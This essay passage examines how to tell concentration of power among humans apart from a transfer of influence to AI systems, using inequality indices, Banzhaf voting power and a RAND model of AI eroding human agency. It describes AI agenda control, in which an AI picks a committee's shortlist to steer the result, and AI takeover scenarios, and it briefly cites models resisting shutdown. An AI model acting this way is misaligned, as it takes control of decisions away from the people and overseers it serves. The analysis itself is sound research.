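Economists have used these methods for decades to separate the world's income inequality into the part between countries and the part within them. The World Inequality Report's *Global inequality from 1820 to now* (2021) applied the Theil index to two centuries of estimates. Differences between countries made up about 10% of global inequality in 1820, over 55% in 1980 and around 30% in 2020. From 1910 to 1980, inequality fell sharply within countries while it kept growing between them, so a single global figure would have hidden these opposite trends. Global inequality remains high. In 2025, the top tenth of adults received 53% of all income and the bottom half received 8%, according to the World Inequality Report's *Global Economic Inequality*.

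The two parts can also move in opposite directions in the same year. A World Bank analysis used L to measure the change in global inequality in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Growing differences between countries raised it by 3.3% and shrinking differences within countries lowered it by 1.2%, for a net rise of 2.1%.

The trend in inequality between groups can depend on very few of the groups. The development researchers Paul and Sumner measured inequality between countries with a Gini coefficient that gives populous countries more weight. The coefficient fell from about 0.68 in 1990 to 0.44 in 2015 and has been roughly flat since. Without China and India, it rose from about 0.55 in 1990 to over 0.62 in 2024.

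Estimates of the current split differ widely. *The present and future of global inequality* (Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman, 2026) measures consumption instead of income, and attributes about 70% of global inequality in 2000 to differences between countries. That share has fallen since, but the paper projects that inequality within countries will make up more than half of the total only by the mid-2030s, although according to the title of its chart, it already does. In the World Inequality Report's income figures, the within-country share had reached about 70% by 2020.

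Much of the disagreement probably comes from how well each source covers the rich. Garcia Rojas, Yonzan and Lakner (2025), in *Global Inequality and Economic Growth*, explain that household surveys often miss the highest incomes and that consumption tends to be less unequal than income. Both make inequality within countries look smaller than it is, which raises the share that seems to lie between them. The World Inequality Database corrects for missing top incomes, but Garcia Rojas and colleagues chose not to use its estimates, partly because the corrections need strong assumptions in poorer countries, where tax records are scarce.

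An index of influence would have the same problem if powerful people exercised much of their influence in private. The measured values of H and T_hum would both be too low, so a society in which a few people had taken control could look like one that had handed control to AI systems.

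## How should AI systems be counted in the population?

The Theil figures for Cases A, B and C all depend on counting the AI systems as one member of the population. Other choices are just as defensible and give very different results. In Case B, 100 people hold half of all influence and AI systems hold the other half. Suppose the AI side consists of one model, which ten companies operate as 100 agents using 900 running copies in total. An analyst could count the model, the companies, the agents or the copies.

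| What counts as one AI system | Number | Influence of the average AI system compared with the average person | T before AI systems had any influence | T in Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | 1 | 100 times as much | 0.01 | 1.62 |
| **Operators** | 10 | 10 times as much | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| **Agents** | 100 | the same | 0.69 | 0 |
| **Running copies** | 900 | one ninth as much | 2.30 | 0.51 |

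In every row of Case B, each person has 0.5% of all influence and the AI systems together have 50%. Influence is equal within each group, so T consists entirely of the between-group term. That term is zero when humans' share of influence matches their share of the population, as it does with 100 AI agents, when humans are half the population and hold half the influence. With 900 copies the term is positive again, but now because the average person has nine times as much influence as the average copy. Counting 10,000 copies would return T to 1.62, its value for a single model.

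Counting agents makes changes in T over time even more misleading. The population starts with 100 agents that have no influence, and Case B raises them to the same level as people. T therefore falls from 0.69 to 0, the value for perfect equality, while humans lose half their influence. Influence is now equal across people and agents, but an indicator that improves as humans lose influence is unsuitable for anyone worried about that loss.

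The count can also change without any change in influence. If companies that ran 100 agents last year run 900 this year, and AI systems still hold half of all influence, the between-group term rises from 0 to 0.51. Someone could also easily manipulate the term. Adding 99 idle copies to the single model in Case B lowers it from 1.62 to 0, because the average AI system then has the same influence as the average person. Total T rises to 2.30, because the AI systems have become very unequal among themselves. H and T_hum stay the same in both examples.

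### What is one AI system?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a story set in 2030 to show why it is hard to define a single AI system. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from another company and send a group of small, cheap agents to probe the router. Three months later, when the cheap agents no longer exist, the FBI comes to his door because one of the agents involved used a defence contractor's network. The assistant and its copies could be counted as one agent, since they started out identical, or as eighteen, since each had its own task and memory.

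Arbel and colleagues would group AI systems into agents by shared goals, because they want legal penalties to work. They compare two pairs of twins. In one pair, Betty cares nothing for Anna, so punishing Anna for what Betty did will not deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. In the other, each twin is content as long as either succeeds, so they will happily let one take the blame for both, and the law should treat them as one. By that standard, a thousand copies of an AI system with one goal would count as a single holder of influence.

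Applying the standard requires knowing what AI systems want and whether they care about their copies, and there is little evidence on either. In one experiment that Arbel and colleagues cite, some models resisted being shut down more often after reading that the computer held their only copy. This suggests that having copies elsewhere matters somewhat to a few models, but it is far from enough to base a population count on. Arbel and colleagues call the problem unsolved and propose avoiding it by creating companies that humans own and AI systems run. Each company would have its own property and a secure digital certificate for its acts. The scholars expect AI systems with the same goals to end up sharing control of the same company. Statisticians could at least count the companies on a register, although companies can form subsidiaries almost as easily as AI systems can copy themselves.

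Philosophers have had the same difficulty locating minds in AI systems. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews the main candidates, including the model, the model running on particular hardware, and the thread of a conversation. No single piece of hardware corresponds to one conversation, and one model can behave very differently in different contexts.

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) counts the roles that AI systems fill for their users, so one model on one cluster of chips that plays a hundred people's virtual friends counts as a hundred. It forecasts hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and possibly billions by 2050, with a 95% range that covers several orders of magnitude. Counting roles is a sensible way to estimate how many AI systems people might come to care about, but it is less suitable for measuring influence. If a hundred virtual friends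 give the same political advice because they run on the same model, their influence is more like that of one adviser with a hundred listeners.

Dahl's subtraction does not settle how many AI systems to count either. If one of 900 identical copies stopped working, the others would probably take over its tasks and no decision would change, so each copy has almost no influence by itself. If all 900 stopped, others could take over half of all influence over the society's decisions. The group's influence can therefore be fairly well defined even when each copy's influence is not.

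### Axioms for holders who cannot be copied

Economists normally justify inequality indices by axioms, and T satisfies the two that concern the population. Anonymity requires that an index stay the same if two people swap incomes. Population replication requires that it stay the same if several identical societies merge into one, which makes countries of different sizes comparable.

Neither axiom determines how many AI systems to count. Replication requires T to stay the same only when the whole society is copied. Two copies of Case B, with 200 people and two AI systems in total, still have a T of 1.62. But if only the AI system copies itself and shares its influence with the copy, T falls to 1.28, and replication doesn't settle whether it should. This gap hardly matters for people, since no one can double one group overnight and leave the rest of society unchanged.

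Anonymity applies only once there is a list of holders, so it cannot help decide who belongs on the list. It also ignores whether a holder is a human or an AI system, which is the information needed here. Suppose that in Case B, with one AI system, the system and one of the people swap shares. A human now holds half of all influence and the AI system holds 0.5%. T is still 1.62, as anonymity requires, but H has risen from 0.5 to 0.995, and a transfer of influence to AI has become a human dictatorship. Only the split into groups shows the difference, and that split depends on how AI systems are counted.

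The intuitions behind these axioms would change even for people if people could copy themselves. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that constitutions would then have to stop elections from being won by whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". They suggest, for example, that the creator of duplicates must share its own vote with them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, add that artificial persons might also merge their duplicates, so they could raise or lower their number at will.

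A reasonable extra axiom for AI systems, then, is that splitting one into several, or merging several into one, should not change the index as long as their combined influence stays the same. Since any collection of AI systems could be merged into one, an index that satisfies this axiom can depend on them only through their total influence, 1 − H. Their population weight must also be constant, regardless of the number of copies.

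### The same problem with human groups

Group sizes complicate comparisons of racial income inequality across countries. Elbers, Lanjouw and colleagues (2005), in *Re-Interpreting Sub-Group Inequality Decompositions*, report that differences between racial groups make up 8% of income inequality in the United States, 16% in Brazil and 38% in South Africa. These shares depend on the sizes of the groups as well as on the gaps in their average incomes, and non-white groups are 28% of the population in the United States, 50% in Brazil and 80% in South Africa. The low American figure is therefore weak evidence that race hardly matters there. Elbers and colleagues suggest that group sizes could explain much of the difference between the three countries.

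That is probably too strong. If there are only two groups and one earns three times as much as the other on average, the between-group term of L is 0.10 when the poorer group is 28% of the population, 0.14 when it is 50% and 0.12 when it is 80%. The actual term, calculated from their figures, is more than eight times as large in South Africa as in the United States, so most of that difference must come from the income gaps. Still, a census can establish the population shares of human groups, whereas the AI share in Case B ranges from 1% to 90% depending on what the analyst counts as a system.

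Elbers and colleagues also object to comparing the between-group term with total inequality. The two can be equal only if everybody within each group has the same income, which never happens. They therefore divide the term by the largest value it could take with the same incomes, group sizes and ranking of groups by average income. They find that maximum by assigning the lowest incomes to the poorest group, the next lowest to the group above it, and so on. The figure rises to 14.7% in the United States, 20% in Brazil and 55% in South Africa. The new measure also changes some country rankings. Panama and Brazil are similar on the conventional measure, at about 17% and 16%, but Panama reaches 36% of its maximum, compared with Brazil's 20%.

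The benchmark fails on the constructed cases, even though it corrects for group sizes. The between-group term is at its maximum whenever every member of one group has more influence than every member of the other. If the AI systems count as one member, this is true of the starting point and Case A, where the AI member has less influence than any human, and of Cases B and C, where it has more. All four societies therefore score 100%, using T because L is infinite in two of them.

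Even with the benchmark, the result still depends on how AI systems are counted. In Case B with 100 equal agents, everyone has the same influence, so the between-group term and its maximum are both zero and the ratio is undefined. In Case C, AI systems hold 20% of the influence. If they count as twenty systems with 1% each, they fall between the strongest ten people, with 3.5% each, and the other ninety, with 0.5% each. The ratio is then about 2%, compared with 100% if they count as one system.

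This objection does not apply to the benchmark's original purpose, which was to measure how strongly income follows race or another inherited characteristic. In one example from the paper that introduced it, every landlord is richer than every serf. Some random variation in income within each class lowers the conventional between-group share without improving the serfs' opportunities, while the new ratio stays at 100%. But the ratio does not measure how much influence has passed from humans to AI systems, because the two groups can be completely separated at almost any amount.

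### Counting great powers

Political scientists faced a version of this problem when measuring how concentrated power is among states. In *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System* (1973), Ray and Singer wanted an index for the major powers from 1816 to 1965, whose number varied between five and eight. They noticed that the usual indices move in opposite directions when the number of countries changes, and that intuitions conflict too. Suppose one of three countries has 90% of military aircraft and keeps its 90% when two more countries join. One could say that inequality has grown, because a fifth of the countries now hold 90% instead of a third. But if these were firms in an industry, an economist would say that the market had become less concentrated, because five firms now share it. Ray and Singer concluded that how an index should respond to a change in number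 depends on the question being asked.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the standard measure of industrial concentration, is the sum of the squared shares. If every unit splits into two equal halves, it falls by half. Some economists consider this a requirement for any measure of concentration. The Gini coefficient does not change at all, and neither does T. Ray and Singer preferred a third response. Their own index is

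CON = √[(Σ sᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)],

where sᵢ is a unit's share and n the number of units. It is 0 when all units are equal and 1 when one has everything, whatever their number, which makes a system of five powers comparable with a system of eight. Splitting every state in two lowered CON from 0.26 to 0.17 in one of their examples.

For Case B, the sum of squares has the advantage that idle copies add nothing to it, because the square of zero is zero. It stays at 0.25 when 99 of them join the single AI system, while CON, like T, changes with the size of the population. But if active systems share the influence, the sum of squares falls to 0.005 with 100 of them and 0.003 with 900. CON falls from 0.50 with one system to 0 with 100, then rises to 0.04 with 900. Ray and Singer only had to compare systems of different known sizes, since historians can usually agree on who the great powers were,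 but no adjustment for n can help when n itself is in doubt.

### Giving AI systems no population weight

The most direct remedy is to count the influence of AI systems but not the systems themselves. Nobody seems to have published an index that does this, but it can be derived from L in a few steps.

Each holder adds pᵢ ln(pᵢ / sᵢ) to L. Let each of the N humans have a population share, pᵢ, of 1/N and each AI system a share of zero. The AI terms then vanish, and what remains is

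L = (1/N) Σ ln(1 / (N sᵢ)),

with the sum over humans only. Now write each person's share of all influence as H times their share of human influence, hᵢ. The logarithm separates the two factors, and

L = −ln H + (1/N) Σ ln(1 / (N hᵢ)) = −ln H + L_hum.

The first term depends only on humans' total influence, and the second, the mean log deviation among humans, depends only on how that influence is distributed among them.

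| | Start | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Transfer: −ln H** | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| **Concentration: L_hum** | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.28 |
| **L** | 0 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

These values are the same whether the AI systems are one model or a million copies. Several problems from the previous section also disappear. The starting point now scores exactly zero, and an AI system with no influence no longer makes L infinite. The transfer term can't fall while H is falling, so its direction doesn't need a separate check.

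The same approach does not work for T, which divides by the population share and therefore becomes infinite if an entity with no population weight has any influence.

The index has costs. It treats an equal division of all influence among humans as the ideal, and any influence that AI systems have of their own as a departure from it, however well they use it. It ignores how AI systems divide influence among themselves, so one all-powerful system and a thousand quarrelling ones look alike. A national index would also need a separate place for foreign governments and companies, since −ln H would otherwise record their influence as a transfer to AI systems. (Influence that a system exercises on behalf of its owner is a different matter, and belongs in H if the owner is among the people counted.)

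The most serious technical cost is one that L always has: L_hum is infinite if even one human has no influence. One can give up some of L's neatness to avoid this. The generalised entropy index with α = ½ also lets AI systems have zero weight, and a similar derivation gives

GE(½) = 4(1 − √H) + √H × GE_hum(½),

where GE_hum(½) is the same index for humans alone. The two terms are 0 and 0.52 in Case A, 1.17 and 0 in Case B, and 0.42 and 0.28 in Case C. The concentration term shrinks as H falls, though less than it does in T.

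### An equivalent in plain influence

An index by the British economist Anthony Atkinson is easier to explain to a minister than logarithms are, because it leads to a figure in ordinary units. For incomes, it starts from the amount that, if everyone received it, would leave society as well off as the actual unequal distribution does. The index, A, is the proportion by which that amount falls short of the average. If A is 0.3, society could give up 30% of its income without being worse off, provided it divided the rest equally.

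Applied to influence, the equivalent amount per person is

(H / N) × (1 − A),

where A is inequality among humans. AI systems again enter only through H. How large A is depends on a parameter, ε, which expresses how much one dislikes inequality. At ε = 1 the equivalent is the geometric mean of people's influence, and 1 − A equals e to the power −L_hum, so the formula contains the same information as the zero-weight index. Other values of ε change the picture considerably.

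| Equivalent influence per person | ε = ½ | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case A** | 0.76% | 0.64% | 0.55% |
| **Case B** | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| **Case C** | 0.68% | 0.61% | 0.55% |
| **Part of the fall in Case C due to transfer** | 57% | 45% | 37% |

Case B stays the same because people there are equal, so aversion to inequality makes no difference. Cases A and C are almost indistinguishable at ε = 2, so anyone using the formula should publish H and A alongside their product. The last row, which uses logarithms as before, shows that whether transfer or concentration did more damage in Case C depends on a value judgement about inequality that cannot be derived from the data. The median, which put transfer at 32%, appears to avoid this judgement but still involves one, because it ignores everyone except the person in the middle.

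With ε below 1, the formula also works when some people have no influence. In the earlier variant of Case A, the forty weakest people lost all their influence, yet the ratio of median to average influence rose. The equivalent at ε = ½ falls from 0.76% to 0.50% in that variant, which seems a much fairer description of the change. At ε = 1 or more, a single person with no influence reduces the equivalent to zero.

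### One total for human power

The measure of aggregate human power that Heitzig and Potham published in August 2026 belongs to the same family, although they arrived at it from another direction. They asked what conditions a total, P, of all individuals' power should meet:

- P depends only on the power of individual humans.
- It does not matter which human has which amount.
- P changes smoothly and rises whenever anyone's power rises.
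- People whose power is the same in two situations do not affect which situation ranks higher.
- Adding an all-powerful person leaves P unchanged.
- Delaying everyone's ability to reach their goals by the same factor does not change the ranking of situations.
- Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raises P, as long as it does not reverse their order.
- Some losses to one person are so grave that no gain to another, equally powerful person can make up for them.
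- If one person's situation consists of two unrelated parts, the power they have in each adds up.

The only formula that meets these conditions is the earlier one, P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), apart from the choice of unit and of ξ, which sets how much extra weight goes to people with little power. Either of the two conditions about inequality could be dropped if the other were kept. An earlier version of the approach, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), explains that the inequality conditions are meant to keep an AI system with this goal from concentrating power in a few hands. At ξ = 1, taking away one person's last choice between two options outweighs any increase in the power of one other person who also started with two options.

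Requiring P to depend only on individual humans has the same effect as giving AI systems a population weight of zero. AI systems affect P only by changing people's power, so no one has to count them. If a person's influence share is proportional to the number of goals they can attain, and N is constant, then P is ξ times the logarithm of Atkinson's equivalent influence at ε = 1 + ξ, minus a constant. The usual choice of ξ = 1 therefore corresponds to the last column of the table above.

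P alone does not reliably separate the two losses. It falls by 0.86 bits in Case A, 1 bit in Case B and 0.87 bits in Case C, so pure concentration (Case A) and a mixture with a good deal of transfer (Case C) look almost the same. Splitting the fall into a part from H and a part from inequality does separate them. The parts are 0 and 0.86 bits in Case A, 1 and 0 in Case B, and 0.32 and 0.55 in Case C. But this split requires knowing H, which cannot be worked out from P alone.

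P also differs from an index of shares because it measures what people can do. Heitzig and Potham give the example of an AI system that does research and tells people everything it finds, though only the system can use some of the findings. If the findings double the number of goals each person can attain, P rises by 1 bit, even if the system gains a thousand times as much. Heitzig and Potham leave open whether this would be a problem. If the population doubles and each person is as powerful as before, P falls by 1 bit, the same drop as in Case B. They expect problems with such questions of population ethics in very large settings, and with deciding who counts as human.

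### Do some AI systems deserve a weight?

Some philosophers would call it unjust to give AI systems no weight. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, an AI system with a mind much like an ordinary adult's. She cannot vote or own property, and the company that made her does not let her form political views because they might annoy customers. The essay argues that this plausibly wrongs her, because a rational being has an interest in having a say over arrangements that affect it. The zero-weight index would count any say she gained as a human loss.

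Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that showing that AI systems feel nothing would not settle whether to count them. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who counted anyone with a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of a good life as a full member of society. They see no reason why a system without feelings could not have both. They think today's systems do not, and that future ones would probably acquire these capacities only if somebody set out to build them in. But if they are right, using a statistic that permanently counts AI systems as zero would mean taking a side in a dispute about citizenship.

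Recognising AI systems as persons would change the numbers even if no influence moved. Suppose that ten AI systems in Case B qualify and each gets the same weight as a human. Humans are then 10/11 of the population. If the ten systems share the AI half of influence equally, the between-group term of L falls from 0.69 to 0.39, because part of what looked like a transfer now counts as the ten systems' fair share.

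The population count would have to prevent AI systems from gaining weight by copying themselves, and the rule Shulman and Bostrom suggest for votes would do this. Each recognised system would receive one unit of weight and divide it among any copies it made. They point out that without such a rule, digital minds would gain control under democratic principles once they had made enough copies of themselves. The rule does not settle whether a slightly retrained version is a copy or a new person.

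An AI person could also be given a different weight from a human. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject simply extending human rights to artificial persons, since beings that can split and merge would need different things from society. Another option is a sliding scale. Shiller scores AI systems from 1 to 3 on five traits, such as having stable goals and being able to learn, and squares the total, so a system with 10 points counts about twice as much as one with 7. If a human counts as the maximum of 15, the between-group term of T for 100 equal AI systems in Case B is 0.08 if they have 10 points each and 0.27 if they have 7. A small disagreement about their traits would therefore more than triple the apparent transfer. Shiller designed the scale to gauge how many digital minds there may be, and using it to decide how much influence each should have would be a stretch.

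It seems better to keep the question of what AI systems deserve out of the measurement. The human share, H, and inequality among humans are the same whatever the answer. If H is 0.5, someone who thinks AI systems deserve nothing can compare it with 1, and someone who would recognise ten AI persons alongside 100 humans can compare it with 10/11.

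## Can the two be told apart by looking at who is able to decide?

H is hard to estimate because it depends on how much influence AI systems have over decisions of every kind. But many institutions publish their decision rules, so readers can work out which groups of members could settle a matter if they agreed. If those groups used to consist of many people and now consist of a few, power has become concentrated. If they now have to include AI systems, or consist entirely of them, some power has passed to AI.

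A *decisive coalition* is a group that can settle an outcome by agreeing. It is *minimal* if it can no longer decide once any member leaves. The members only have to want the same outcome, and they need not bargain or even know one another.

*Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) gives the example of three shareholders who hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes in a company that decides by simple majority. Any two of them have a majority and none has one alone, so all three have equal power. If the smallest shareholder were an AI system acting for nobody, counting votes would put AI's influence over the company at 15%, when a third would be more accurate. If the largest shareholder bought another 3% of the votes, the other two would have no power.

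### How much a vote counts

A standard measure of power in yes-or-no votes is the Banzhaf index. The American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed it in 1965, unaware that the British scientist Lionel Penrose had published much the same idea in 1946. In a body with n members, the n − 1 members other than i can divide into yes and no votes in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways. The *absolute* Banzhaf index of member i is the fraction of these divisions in which i's vote changes the result:

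Bᵢ = (divisions of the others in which i's vote decides) / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

This is Dahl's subtraction applied to voting. If everyone else voted by tossing a fair coin, Bᵢ would be the probability that a proposal passes when i votes for it, minus the probability that it passes when i votes against it. Each of the three shareholders decides the result when the other two disagree, which happens in two of the four ways they can vote, so each has an index of 0.5.

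Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, apply the measure to the European Council of Ministers of 1958. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, and a proposal needed 12 of the 17 to pass. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the others cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. Its index was therefore 0, compared with 5/16 for France. If every country had voted at random, Luxembourg would still have been on the winning side half the time, which in Barry's terms is luck without decisiveness.

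### What normalising hides

The *normalised* Banzhaf index divides each member's absolute index by the sum of everyone's. The results add up to 1, as influence shares do, but they cannot show a loss that all members suffer equally. Felsenthal and Machover compare a committee of three under majority rule and under unanimity. Under majority rule, each member has an absolute index of 0.5. Under unanimity, a member's vote matters only if both of the others are in favour, so the absolute index is 0.25. The normalised index is one third in both cases.

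If the committee switched to unanimity, its members would lose influence that nobody else gained. The committee would be less able to act, because only one of the eight possible divisions would pass a proposal, instead of four. Influence shares don't show this kind of loss, just as they didn't when spam paralysed the planning office. The absolute index does show it, unlike H and the inequality indices.

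A voter's normalised index can rise while its power falls. When Spain and Portugal joined the European Community in 1986, the absolute index of every existing member fell, with Germany's dropping from 0.195 to 0.140. Ireland lost less than most, so its normalised index rose. Felsenthal and Machover warn that the normalised index is reliable only for comparing voters under the same rule. Anyone tracking an institution as AI systems join it or its rules change therefore also needs the absolute index.

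### The RAND model

In April 2026, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, used coalitions to describe how people might lose the ability to shape collective decisions. They propose following three things over time:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, meaning which groups can decide
- the size of the minimal coalitions
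- the composition of the minimal coalitions, including how many members are human.

Their model describes three ways AI can erode human agency. *Human disenfranchisement* leaves fewer people in deciding roles. *AI enfranchisement* gives AI systems the power to decide, which changes who belongs to decisive groups. With *AI agenda control*, people still make the final choice, but AI systems shape which options reach them.

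These pathways do not correspond exactly to concentration and transfer. Suppose a five-person committee decides by majority, and two members leave because AI has made their expertise redundant. If nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can decide, and each one's absolute index rises from 0.375 to 0.5. AI caused the change, but the people who stayed gained the power, so formally this is concentration among humans.

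### A committee of five

With all five seats filled, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows how these coalitions change as AI systems join the committee or one member takes over. The AI systems here do not act on anyone's behalf. The last column gives the sum of the human members' normalised Banzhaf indices.

| | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | All human | All AI | Humans' normalised index |
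|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Five humans** | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| **Three humans, two AI systems** | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| **Two humans, three AI systems** | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| **Five humans, AI system with a veto** | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 65% |
| **One human with sole authority** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| **One AI system with sole authority** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

When two AI systems replace two of the people, there are still ten coalitions of three, but only one is all human. Six contain one AI system and three contain both. A record of only the number and size of the coalitions would not show this change. It also would not distinguish a human dictator from an AI one, since each forms a single coalition of one. To show whether the final decider is human, the record must include who is in each coalition.

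The size of the minimal coalitions can also be misleading. If an AI system is given a veto over the five humans, they can no longer pass anything by themselves, even if all five agree. Yet the minimal coalitions grow from three members to four, which looks like wider participation.

The normalised index also doesn't show whether the humans can still pass a proposal on their own. When two AI systems have seats on the committee, the three humans can do so by voting together, but when an AI system has a veto, they can't. Yet the index gives the humans 60% in the first case and 65% in the second, which makes the veto look like the smaller loss. The humans also lose this ability when a third AI system takes a seat, but their index falls by 20 points, the same as for any other seat. Looking at which coalitions can win shows such a threshold better than looking at shares of power.

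Checking whether the members of minimal coalitions are humans or AI systems detects transfer but can miss concentration. Every minimal coalition is all human whether five people decide as equals or one person is in sole charge. The number of people who belong to at least one minimal coalition separates these two cases, because it falls from five to one. So with coalitions, as with influence shares, it takes at least two numbers to tell concentration from transfer.

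When votes have different weights, even the composition of the minimal coalitions can mislead. According to Felsenthal and Machover, Luther Martin, a delegate to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, measured a voter's power by the number of minimal coalitions the voter belonged to. Napel shows how this method can go wrong, using five members who have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes and need 51 to pass a proposal. The member with 20 votes belongs to two of the five minimal coalitions, while each member with 15 belongs to three. If an AI system with 15 votes trades places with the human who has 20, the number of all-human minimal coalitions rises from two to three. That would suggest the AI system has lost power, although its absolute index has risen from 3/16 to 5/16.

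The coalition needed to make a decision in practice may also be larger than the official one. A president with sole authority on paper still depends on officials who could refuse. If AI systems that never refuse replace those officials, the real minimal coalition shrinks to one human. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, warned that a perfectly obedient AI-run bureaucracy would let leaders sidestep human checks. An analyst who counted the AI systems as members of the coalition would mistake this concentration of power for a transfer of influence to AI.

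### One coalition for every choice

In the most extreme case of Moon and Boudreaux's model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They treat this as the point of irreversibility and propose monitoring how far away it is.

The idea has roots in social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions, and above all in a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Suppose a group must turn its members' rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. Arrow proved that any method meeting a few mild conditions makes one member a dictator. Under such conditions the decisive coalitions form a structure called an ultrafilter, as *Survey of Various Fuzzy and Uncertain Decision-Making Methods* (2026) explains. For any set of voters, either that set or everyone outside it is decisive, but never both. In an ultrafilter, the overlap of two decisive coalitions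 must also be decisive. If one keeps taking overlaps in a finite group, a single person remains, who belongs to every decisive coalition and can decide alone. (Infinite societies can escape, as *Arrow’s theorem, ultrafilters* (2023) recounts, which is little help to a committee.)

Majority rule among five people avoids a dictator because it breaks the rule about overlaps. Members 1, 2 and 3 can decide together, and so can members 3, 4 and 5, but member 3, the only person in both groups, cannot decide alone. The drawback is that the committee's preferences may form a cycle, with majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A.

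A single minimal coalition is a weak warning sign unless one knows who is in it. It could be a human dictator or an AI system, but it could also be all citizens, if every one of them must agree to a decision. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says that an end state with AI systems in control would be hard to reverse because the systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. Most of these obstacles would not apply where every citizen must agree.

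### An AI system that writes the shortlist

Now suppose that all five committee members are human and that an AI system chooses which two of ten options they vote on. There are still ten minimal coalitions of three, all of them human, and each member's absolute index is still 0.375.

An AI system that chooses which two of ten options a committee votes on may have gained almost complete control over the result, even though the humans still vote freely. Suppose a majority of the committee prefers each option to every higher-numbered one. Option 1 would win if the members compared all ten, but the system can get option 9 adopted by pairing it with option 10. It can bring about any result except option 10. Even a system with no preferences would do damage if it chose the pair at random. Option 1 appears in only nine of the 45 possible pairs, so its chance of winning would drop from certainty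 to one in five.

Boudreaux considers agenda control the subtlest of the three pathways, because people would not know about the options that AI had excluded. Counting coalitions fails for a similar reason. The count starts when the committee receives the two options, after most of the decision has been made.

Starting the count before the AI system draws up its list solves much of the problem. If the outcome is which of the ten options the committee adopts, three humans can no longer guarantee option 1, since the system might leave it off the list. The minimal coalitions that can guarantee it consist of the AI system and any three humans. There are ten of these four-member coalitions, and none is all human, exactly as when the AI system had a veto. This count still understates the system's influence, because the system can rule out any eight options by itself, whereas an ordinary veto only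 preserves the status quo. The correction also depends on a record of the options that the system discarded, because without one an outside observer sees only five people choosing between two proposals.

Political scientists had a similar argument about the European Union, where the European Commission proposes laws and the Council of Ministers votes on them. Critics objected that power indices for the Council ignored the Commission's control of the agenda, and that the final vote was often almost a formality after long negotiations. Felsenthal and Machover replied that one can combine the rules of several bodies into a single rule and calculate power under that rule.

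Napel is less satisfied with the standard indices because they also ignore strategy, such as when a proposer offers only what will pass. He recommends measuring how sensitive the final result is to each participant's preferences, which brings voting power closer still to Dahl's subtraction. A 2011 comparison by Napel and Mika Widgrén found that the simple indices were fairly good first approximations for the European institutions. The example of the committee with an AI shortlist suggests that the indices can be much less accurate when the proposer has many options to choose from and the voters cannot amend its list.

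### When AI members vote alike

The Banzhaf index treats every possible split of the voters into yes and no as equally likely. As *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) explains, this assumes that voters decide independently and are as likely to vote yes as no. Neither assumption is safe when the voters are AI systems, since several might run on the same model. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) predicts that a few companies and models will dominate, at least at first, so that a few could in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make.

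In the committee with two humans and three AI systems, each human has an absolute index of 0.375 if everyone votes independently, but 0 if the three systems always vote alike, because they then have a permanent majority. In a committee with three humans and two AI systems, each human's index falls from 0.375 to 0.25 if the two systems always vote together, and the pair has an index of 0.75. So the number of AI systems with seats matters less than how often they agree. One could estimate that from voting records or by giving the systems the same test cases.

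On the other hand, the coalition approach handles idle copies clearly better than the Theil index, which they could distort severely. A thousand copies of an AI system without a vote would belong to no minimal coalition and would not change anyone's Banzhaf index. Copying affects power only if it also brings votes or lets a system divide the votes it has. Even then, the gain may be modest. *Worst-case Bounds on Power vs. Proportion in Weighted Voting Games* (2021) cites a 2011 result that dividing one's votes between exactly two identities can at most double one's Banzhaf power.

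### Beyond the committee room

Without a voting rule, it is harder to tell who is able to decide. There is no rule for which firms, customers and pricing systems must agree before insurance premiums change, and no one votes on which news stories spread. An AI adviser with no vote has a Banzhaf index of zero, even if the committee always follows its recommendation.

Felsenthal and Machover accept this limit. They say that such indices measure only the power that comes from the rule itself and are mainly useful for designing constitutions. Actual influence also depends on diplomacy, on how members' preferences differ and on how strongly they hold them. Felsenthal and Machover wrote in 2003 that no one had found a satisfactory practical way to measure actual influence.

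Boudreaux suggests some signs that would help fill the gap, including how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the system's authority is. A low override rate is ambiguous because people may follow advice out of habit or because it is good. A more informative test would be to show similar committees different recommendations on the same case and see whether their decisions differ.

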